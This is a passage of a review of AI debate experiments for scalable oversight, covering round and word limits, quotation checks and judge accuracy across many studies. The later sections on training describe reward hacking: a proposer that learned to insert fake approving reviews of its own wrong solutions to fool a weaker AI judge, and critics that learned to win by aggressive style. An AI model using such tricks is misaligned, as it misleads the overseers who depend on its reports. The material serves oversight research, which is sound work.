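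The experiment also varied the number of rounds and the total amount of text together, so either might explain the decline. With up to 150 words per speech, a six-round debate can run to 1,800 words and a one-round debate to only 300. To separate the two effects, researchers could give each debater 450 words in total, split over one, three or six rounds.

Despite these results, Khan's team used three rounds in all its main experiments. This was the fewest that let a debater criticise the opponent in the second round and answer criticism in the third. It also let a human judge ask two questions. Human judges in earlier research had ended debates too soon, and the team wanted to avoid that mistake. The team did not vary the number of rounds with human judges. In the questionnaire, no judge said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

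A later experiment found that a slightly higher number of rounds worked best. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated how to rate the safety of chatbot answers, with Qwen3-14B making the ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the reference ratings was 0.571 with no debate, 0.696 after one round and 0.733 after three. It then fell to 0.726 after four rounds and 0.722 after five, a drop too small to mean much. More than three quarters of the total gain came from the first round.

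Extra rounds don't seem to make debaters more realistic about their own case either. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) added a second rebuttal to debates between AI models and asked each debater to estimate its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 49.7% at the start to 58.6% by the closing speeches, although the true average cannot exceed 50% because only one side can win. The study included only 28 of these longer debates and did not measure whether a judge chose correctly. But if the debaters' growing confidence shows in their speeches, a longer debate makes both sides sound more certain without giving the judge more evidence.

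### One criticism or a longer exchange

In the hidden-text test, a judge might need several rounds because each speech can reveal more of the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed that reason in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by showing judges the whole problem and a proposed solution. The judges had to decide whether the solution was correct.

One model, the proposer, wrote the solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, then stated whether it agreed and why. Two more rounds followed, in which both wrote at the same time. The researchers compared this full debate with three shorter or one-sided versions:

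- **Critic's opening only:** the judge saw the solution and the critic's first speech, without the later rounds.
- **Consultancy:** the judge saw the solution and the proposer's defence of it, but no critic.
- **Solution only:** the judge saw the solution and nothing else.

The tasks were 976 programming problems, where hidden tests determined whether a solution was correct, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where a solution had to match a target grid exactly. Each of the five pairings matched a stronger debater with a weaker judge.

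The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because most of the solutions were correct and a judge could score well on accuracy by accepting everything. For correct solutions, F1 combines the share of accepted solutions that were correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted. F1 for wrong solutions is calculated the same way, using rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. In one set of puzzles, a judge who accepted every solution would have 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378 out of 1.

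Debate beat consultancy clearly in three of the five pairings. In the table, the numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1 points, 95% interval) | Verdicts that stayed the same without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 99.2% |
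| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 86.6% |

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. With Gemini, for instance, the judge accepted a wrong solution in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates. Hearing only the proposer's defence tended to make judges more likely to accept a solution, whether or not it was right.

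Nearly all of this benefit came from the critic's first speech. For Gemini, removing both later rounds changed one of 120 verdicts. In the three pairings where debate helped, full debates and debates with only the critic's opening were statistically indistinguishable, and leaving out the later rounds roughly halved the tokens the models processed per question.

In the weakest pairing, by contrast, the later rounds changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejecting the solution to accepting it. The error rate hardly changed, because about as many verdicts became wrong as became right. Rebuttals can therefore change many of a weak judge's verdicts without making the judge more accurate.

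In June 2026, the researchers added three pairings on mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. Here are the macro-F1 scores for all four formats:

| Debater and judge | Full debate | Critic's opening only | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
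| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The later rounds again brought no consistent gain. In every row, letting the proposer defend its solution lowered the score compared with showing the solution alone. This matters particularly for the two weaker pairings. Debate with gpt-oss looks better than consultancy, but the judge did just as well with no speeches.

### How often judges checked the critic's claims

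To explain why debate helped some judges and not others, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and label how the judge reached each verdict. A judge counted as verifying if it did some work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input or working out a puzzle's rule. The rates below cover correct verdicts only.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
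|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the two pairings where debate did not help, judges checked less once a critic had spoken and relied on the critic's opinion instead. Judges in the other three pairings kept checking.

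In one programming example, a program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program rejected only totals below 3. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge tried the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through its own new test case and found the error.

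In the second, a program gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The critic identified this case but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss-20B judge then wrote a table of checks that wrongly described the program as having a special rule for zero, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The later rounds may have prompted the weaker judges to check more, since they checked more often in full debates than with the critic's opening alone. The 15-point difference for gpt-oss could be due to chance, because the rate in each condition is uncertain by 10 to 13 points. The difference for the smaller Qwen judge was 28 points, but its verdicts got no better, as checking only helps if the judge can do it correctly.

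The high rates are also only limited reassurance, because no person checked the labels and the judge's own work may do little more than confirm what the critic found. In the June update, the researchers compared judges' recall, the share of cases they got right, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. The Qwen3.5-35B judge appeared to verify almost every time, yet its recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. Some drop is natural because critics make more mistakes on hard problems, but the researchers suspected that judges were often accepting the critic's view without properly checking it.

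For debate to help, the critic also had to know something the judge did not. Where debate helped, the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was when shown only the solution. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a copy of the 122B debater reduced the gain from debate from 14.0 points to 3.3. A simpler prompt for the original judge reduced the gain to 7.3, mostly by improving the judge's performance in consultancy. Much of the original gain therefore came from the judge's poor performance without a critic.

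One reader objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because it rewards judges who give a balanced mix of verdicts. The researchers recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and wrong solutions, and the gains in the three successful pairings were still 13 to 14 points. The reader's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that the critic was free to agree and both models could win, so the setup was closer to an AI reviewer helping a grader than to a contest between opponents. A critic with no stake in winning has less reason to mislead the judge in its opening, so the proposer has less to correct in a rebuttal. The finding that rebuttals add nothing may therefore not carry over to debates in which one side has to defend a falsehood.

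### Removing every speech

An earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako (February 2026) removed all the speeches, leaving the judge with only the proposed solutions. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every condition. Debate did worst on programming tasks where two GPT-5-mini debaters each proposed a solution to a GPT-5-nano judge. The judge accepted wrong solutions 30% of the time without speeches and 90% of the time after a debate. Adding the speeches changed 21% of the verdicts, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

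The benchmark was part of the problem, because some of its tests rejected programs that followed the instructions. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but the test for 1 to 10 January expected nine dates instead of ten. A judge persuaded by a sound defence of the ten-date program would be marked wrong. The researchers later traced the 90% figure to errors and ambiguities like this one, and a fuller review found problems in 57% of the original tasks, so the result is weak evidence that debate misleads judges on programming tasks. On the ARC puzzles, which have exact answers, showing only the solutions still did as well as the best format with speeches.

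### Fixed limits and low limits

The researchers set the number of turns in all these debates in advance. They tested how many turns to allow, but did not compare fixed-length debates with ones that could continue until one side gave up. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence that fixing the number of turns prevents a debater from winning by attrition. A fixed limit can also be too high, as six rounds was for Khan's weaker judges.

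For AI judges, the evidence favours a low limit on the number of turns. Khan's team found no gain beyond two rounds when the judge couldn't see the text, and Elasky's team found none beyond the critic's first speech when the judge could see everything. Both results concern verdicts on finished debates. Kenton and colleagues found that, during training, a further turn helped a judge they had deliberately weakened.

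The case for a low limit on turns is much weaker with human judges, because neither team varied the number of turns for them. A low limit also conflicts with the formal models in which opponents narrow a large dispute down to one checkable step, since each narrowing step takes another turn. The debaters in these experiments instead wrote short essays for and against an answer, and a second essay often added little to the first.

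Likewise, a word limit can be equal for both sides without being tight. The tournament supports an equal limit, at least for a judge like GPT-4-Turbo, because one side could gain by writing more than the other. It gives no reason to prefer 100 words each to 300. Of these experiments, only Khan's comparison of short and long speeches tested whether shorter speeches are better, and only with human judges. The results did not clearly favor shorter speeches.

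## Studies that used the rules without varying them

Many debate experiments keep their rules fixed and vary something else, usually whether the AI has an opponent. Suppose judges reach 80% accuracy in debate and 70% in consultancy, where the AI has no opponent, with a 100-word cap in both. Without the cap, the figures might have been 85% and 75%, which would mean the cap lowered accuracy. They might also have been 70% and 70%, which would mean debate helped only because of the cap. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it measures only what an opponent adds under the cap.

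Comparing studies gives a little evidence about whether a rule matters. If debate helps judges in an experiment without the rule, debate can work without it, and if debate fails in an experiment that enforced the rule, the rule is not enough to make debate work. These inferences are rough because the studies also differ in their debaters, judges and questions, and in what they compare debate with.

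### Short debates between human writers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about QuALITY stories. Each argument had up to 500 characters and one to three snippets of up to 250 characters. Writers chose snippets by highlighting text in the story, so they could not invent them. For each judge who picked the answer they had defended, writers earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

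The researchers gave the 194 judges only 90 seconds with the full text of the story, which was long enough to search it but not to read it. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the snippets, and some saw the story, the snippets and the arguments. The researchers broke accuracy down by how they had chosen the wrong answer.

| What the judges saw | Accuracy across the three groups of questions |
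|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5% to 70.2% |
| Story and snippets | 72.3% to 74.0% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% |

The snippets helped Parrish's judges, but the arguments did not. The judges could click on a snippet to see it highlighted in the story, which gave them some protection against misleading extracts. Khan's team later found a similar result with an AI judge, which did best when debaters could only quote.

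Judges were slightly more likely to pick an answer with a longer argument, by about 1.2 percentage points for every 10 extra words. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length didn't help judges identify the correct answer. A cap of 500 characters allows only 80 or 90 words, so even a 40-word difference would shift the choice by about five points. The cap probably limited the effect, but judges still favoured longer arguments within it. Each additional snippet had a larger effect, at 4.2 points.

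In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they ignored the arguments because they found them misleading. Judges who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who read them.

The researchers suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a rebuttal to each argument. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group and had up to five minutes for each judgement. They could abstain, and the researchers tried both weak and strong financial incentives for abstaining when unsure.

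| Incentive to abstain | What the judges saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Story and snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak | The same, with arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong | Story and snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong | The same, with arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

When abstentions were excluded, the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy. With only sixteen judges, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, so poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result. At least 85% of the sampled rebuttals clearly addressed the argument they were meant to attack.

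After the pilot, many judges said they had relied on the snippets, mostly to rule out an answer. Several had picked the answer with the more detailed argument. A length cap does not remove this cue, because one speech can still look more detailed than another of the same length.

### Longer debates with a judge who decides when to stop

Michael's team used the same kind of question but hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were 84% accurate in debate and 74% accurate in consultancy, a narrowly statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

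This does not contradict Parrish's results. Michael and colleagues point out that their judges could question the debaters, had no story to skim, and could keep the debate going until they were satisfied. The two teams also made different comparisons. Parrish's team tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotations, while Michael's team tested whether an opponent helps a judge who must rely on an expert. Michael's team never showed judges the quotations alone, the condition in which Parrish's judges did best.

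The researchers chose their limits based on pilot debates. Debaters did not always fill longer speeches, and shorter ones sometimes left too little room for a coherent argument. The team also tried debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. Some debaters fell into repeating the same arguments. Other debates ended too soon because the honest debater thought they had already won. These informal trials are among the few attempts at debates with no limit on turns.

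In the final version, the penalty for each extra round was small. A well-calibrated judge who was 90% sure would gain by continuing if another round raised their confidence to 92%. Many judges still stopped too early, perhaps because another round also took time and effort.

Under the same character limits and with the same certified quotations, GPT-4 debaters did no better than GPT-4 consultants. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. The rules allowed debaters to present good evidence but could not make them do it. The two human debaters together showed the judge an average of 362 characters of new quotation per round, out of a possible 500, while the GPT-4 debaters showed 127. Repeats of earlier quotations made up 35% of the quoted text in the GPT-4 debates and 3% in the human ones.

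The team then looked for the causes of the wrong verdicts in human debates. A debate could have several.

| Problem | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater exploited a false intuition | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| A debater did not respond to the other | 21% |
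| The judge misread the question | 17% |
| The judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% |

With only about 24 wrong verdicts, 8% is two debates and 13% is three, so at most five mistakes involved style or superficial behaviour. The rules may have limited empty persuasion, or these judges may never have been very susceptible to it. The researchers may also have missed some cases, since rhetoric is hard to spot, as most participants in Liu's experiment found.

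### Verified quotations in some tasks but not others

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covers nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three reading tasks, the judge could not see the article, and software verified the debaters' quotations. In the other six tasks, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and the debaters had no quotation tool.

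Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds in every task and were told to keep each turn within 150 words. The judges were four AI models, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro, though only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions. For the quotation tool, the researchers changed the word "quote" in Khan's prompts to "passage", because when debaters were asked for quotes, they looked only for lines spoken by characters and found nothing in articles that had no characters.

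In the reading tasks, three of the four judges did clearly better after a debate than when they answered without the article, while the fourth, Gemma 7B, did not improve. All four did best when they could read the article.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. On the text questions, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate when they answered alone. On the image questions, accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and direct answering.

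The reading tasks hid the article from the judge, so quotations might have helped either by leaving less room for empty persuasion or by giving the judge information about the article. The gains on these tasks therefore don't show that the quotation check reduced empty persuasion.

The evidence favours the simpler explanation, that quotations supply facts. In Parrish's first experiment, snippets improved accuracy even when judges saw no arguments, so the snippets had no persuasive prose to counteract. Quotations also did little to protect judges from a persuasive consultant. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the human consultants' quotations revealed 5.8% of the average story, compared with 3.5% for the debaters' quotations, yet the consultants' judges made more mistakes.

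A quotation check also seems unlikely to have prevented the mistakes in the tasks without quotations. The researchers read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit the wrong answer. In two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

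Judges can learn a fact from a quotation only if they have reason to believe it. Verification may therefore have mattered a lot in the reading tasks, even if it did not make judges less sensitive to tone or length. Elasky's team found a similar pattern where the judge could see everything. Debate helped only when the critic knew something that the judge did not.

The researchers did vary one of the five rules. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, which agrees with the other evidence that AI judges gain little from later rounds.

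### Debates about claims on which people have opinions

The judges in the hidden-text experiments had no reason to favour either answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, which received reference sources for each claim and had to cite them. Every session lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

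| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The sceptics did only slightly better with debate than with consultancy, and that difference could be due to chance. Judges with mainstream views did 15 points better with debate. Much of that difference came from consultants talking judges out of a correct answer. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

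The consultants also had to cite sources, but they still misled people. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a consultant argued against it. A citation shows where a claim supposedly comes from, but the judge may not know whether the source supports the claim or what other sources found.

Rahman and colleagues also had two AI models label the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. By both models' labels, a speaker presented conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates, compared with 43% to 56% of consultancies. Emotional appeals and attempts to build rapport were rare. The citation requirement may have encouraged debaters to argue from evidence, but GPT-4o may argue that way without it. The label doesn't mean the evidence was sound, because consultants defending false answers used this strategy almost as often as those defending true ones.

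The judge's setup can matter as much as the rules. In the same study, GPT-4o judged debates with 69.8% accuracy, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to 77.3% when researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew these details. Gains of this size could easily hide or mimic a safeguard's effect when researchers compare separate studies.

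The experiment by Carro and colleagues with three rounds of 100-word speeches had no source text and no quotation check. Its results suggest that people can benefit from debate without verified quotations, but the evidence is fairly weak. Although the improvement was statistically significant, the group had only about 90 people, judging by the reported percentages, and a final accuracy of 57.6% in a group that small is compatible with guessing. The judges also started below 50% accuracy, partly because the researchers deliberately included many people with a false belief about the general topic.

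A majority vote among several judges who had read a debate did somewhat better, with accuracy rising from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards brought no further gain; accuracy in the groups that did so was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Small AI judges could do much worse than people under the same rules. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% before the debates to 47.5% after them. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same instruction, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. A word limit and a fixed number of rounds evidently do not make a debate safe for every judge. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because without such instructions Gemma-3-4B and the larger AI judges started with 72% to 93% of their answers right, so they had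 more correct answers to lose.

### Agreement instead of advocacy

Every rule so far tries to restrain debaters who want to win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed the contest. They took 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. The models then worked through up to five turns:

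1. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the premise or step on which they disagree.
2. It reconsiders how likely each answer is to be correct.
3. It either keeps its own answer or adopts the other model's, and explains why.
4. The exchange ends as soon as the two models agree.

A weaker model read the transcript and gave the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, the models had to defend their original answers for all five turns.

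| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Five turns of debate | 49.2% |
| Five turns from each model, written independently | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, by as much as 27.5 points. In the tests comparing judges of different strength, disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges by 6.3 points on average, while stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

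Disagreement resolution probably helped the weakest judges most because it left them little to decide. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Nearly all of its mistakes therefore came from the models agreeing on a wrong answer, which happened on roughly a third of the questions. A judge who ignored the discussion and always chose the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution achieved.

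The discussions and debates also differed in length, not only in the models' goal, because a discussion could end early while a debate always ran to five turns. Judges did better with independent arguments than with debate, so the long exchange of rebuttals may have confused them. The weaker judges in Khan's study also became less accurate when debates ran to many rounds.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason in good faith. The rules for debate are meant for cases where that assumption may fail. Without a contest, a model has less reason to impress the judge, but it can still persuade the other model with a confident tone. A model may also give in without good reason, as one did in Shu's panels.

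The table lists the rules in force in each of these experiments.

| Study | Rules in force | Task | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Genuine snippets, 500-character arguments, one turn | Questions about stories, 90 seconds with the text | 194 people | Snippets helped, arguments did not |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Genuine snippets, one argument and one rebuttal | Questions about stories, five minutes with the text | 16 people | No significant effect from arguments or rebuttals |
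| Michael and colleagues | Certified quotations, 750-character speeches, a charge for extra rounds | Questions about hidden stories | People | Human debaters: 84% in debate, 74% in consultancy. GPT-4: 78% and 80% |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, reading tasks | Verified quotations, 150 words a turn, three rounds | Questions about hidden articles | Four AI models | Three judges did clearly better than when answering alone |
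| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, other tasks | 150 words a turn, three rounds | Mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and images, with nothing hidden | Four AI models (one for images) | Mixed |
| Rahman and colleagues | Cited sources, three rounds | Claims about COVID-19 | 68 people | Debate: 63.2% → 70.1%. Consultancy: 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 100 words a turn, three rounds | Unfamiliar science and technology | People and AI models | People: 41.3% → 57.6%. AI models: mixed |
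| Jiang and colleagues | At most five turns, with models free to change their answers | Expert-level multiple-choice questions | Weaker AI models | 62.1%, compared with 49.2% in debate |

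## Training runs in which debaters learn to win

Most debaters in the experiments so far were not trained to persuade the judge, although the original proposal was to train them. They followed a prompt, or at most drafted several speeches and submitted the one that a scoring model rated highest. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a safeguard than prompting because it makes debaters more likely to repeat anything that persuades the judge, whether or not it bears on the answer.

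If a model uses a certain trick in one speech out of 1,000, submitting the best of 16 drafts can raise that rate to at most 1.6%. Training has no such limit, because each time the model wins with the trick, it becomes a little more likely to use it again. Eventually the trick may appear in almost every speech.

Models may also learn tricks for persuading a judge more easily than they learn the subject. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers to mathematics problems, it did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. When they rewarded it for convincing an AI judge, that gap was much smaller. They suggest that a judge's blind spots are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question.

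### Early runs with verified quotations

Two early projects trained debaters on the hidden-text test. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for either answer to a question about a story. Each debater gave one speech without seeing the other's. Software checked and marked the quotations much as in Khan's experiment. Debaters could quote as much as they liked. Radhakrishnan was ready to penalise them if they started copying whole passages, but the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant.

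The trained debaters beat their earlier versions. Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and the later versions seemed better at finding evidence. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Training the judge did help, raising its accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A second judge, given the same training questions but no arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first had learned something about reading debates. This approach improves the judge instead of restricting the debaters, but it requires a supply of questions with known answers.

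Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate before a fixed judge, a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that they had already trained on human verdicts. At each turn they sampled two speeches from the small model, played both versions of the debate to the end, and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side.

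Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, a small but highly significant gain. Training a consultant in the same way brought no clear improvement. By the end of training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start, while the consultant used 70% fewer quotations, a drop that was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in the first.

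The consultant could also quote the story, so the ability to quote was not enough to make a model rely on evidence. Arnesen and colleagues think an opponent helps because an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one. The debater's methods also worked on a judge it had not trained with. Across training, its success with the original judge and its success with an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98. For the consultant, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that it had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

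Replies did little to improve the judge's accuracy. Verdicts were as accurate in debates with one speech each as in debates with two, which matches the experiments that varied the number of rounds without training. When the judge read arguments from two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's case, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in debate.

Neither project trained debaters without the quotation check, so they don't show whether trained debaters would have started inventing quotations if nobody had checked.

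### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton's team replaced the hidden text with competition mathematics, where the judge sees everything but may not be able to follow it. A proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a judge decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. The proposer and critic are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts, and both can reason privately before they write. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which does not change during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the proposer started slightly below that accuracy but soon passed it.

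The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. In debate training, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. In a baseline with no critic, the judge read the solution alone, and the proposer's reward was still its share of the votes. A further run rewarded the proposer for the correct answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a perfect judge could achieve.

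To detect reward hacking, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *c* and *d* the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Then:

coefficient = (*a* × *d* − *b* × *c*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

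A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge who guesses scores about 0. With 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones, a judge who accepts 63 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones scores 0.61. If the proposer then learns to make wrong solutions convincing, so that the judge accepts 69 correct and 27 wrong ones, the score falls to 0.20. The judge's plain accuracy would fall only from 84% to 72%, which greatly understates the problem.

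In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's coefficient fell steadily. With a critic, the coefficient stayed high for much longer, and accuracy rose to a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

| How the proposer earned its reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 3 | 72.6% |
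| Judge also reads a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 1 | 77.3% |

Better supervision could have raised the baseline's peak of 72.6 by at most 4.7 points, to 77.3. Debate raised it by 2.1 points, or 45% of that gap. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

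The stability matters more than the two points because finding the baseline's peak requires an answer key, and anyone with an answer key would train on that instead. A developer without one would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model, because the reward would keep rising as the model got worse.

### What the proposer learned without a critic

The baseline proposer learned an unusual form of empty persuasion, writing favourable reviews of its own solutions. The prompt had warned of an opponent named Bob, although no critic took part in these runs. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained passages imitating Bob or the judge, and by 60% of the way through, nearly all did.

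In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters during the day, in order, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes next. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. The proposer then added an imaginary review to its solution, "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws," and the judge accepted the solution.

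A proposer can add such a review to any solution, right or wrong, so it gives the judge no evidence that the solution is right. As training went on, the judge also checked less, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a real critic in the debate, the proposer did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Kenton's team also tried to fix the baseline without adding a critic. In one version, the proposer had to write numbered steps of limited length so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and eventually fell faster. The researchers suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. In another version, the judge chose between two solutions, and the proposer learned to exploit this setup even faster than the baseline.

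### Word limits on the critic

The researchers limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, but set no limit on the original solution. They penalized longer speeches in proportion to the excess, and did not count private reasoning toward the limit.

The only evidence for what happens without a limit comes from the preliminary runs in which the critic came to win almost every debate. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed, but they give no accuracy figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. They still conclude that, with current models, debate training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

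One would expect a collapse if the critic always wins. Training improves the proposer by comparing the rewards of its different attempts. If the judge rejects correct and wrong solutions alike, every attempt gets zero reward, and the proposer has no difference to learn from.

The researchers did one run at each of the three limits, plus a fourth with a different prompt for the critic. They report that the runs at different limits developed similarly and reached similar peaks, varying about as much as repeated runs of the baseline. They therefore pooled all four, so the 74.7% is an average over the limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. These runs give no reason to prefer 50 words to 150, and the researchers did not test where between 150 words and no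 limit the trouble begins.

The stated cost is clarity, but the researchers did not measure how often a limit kept the critic from explaining a real error.

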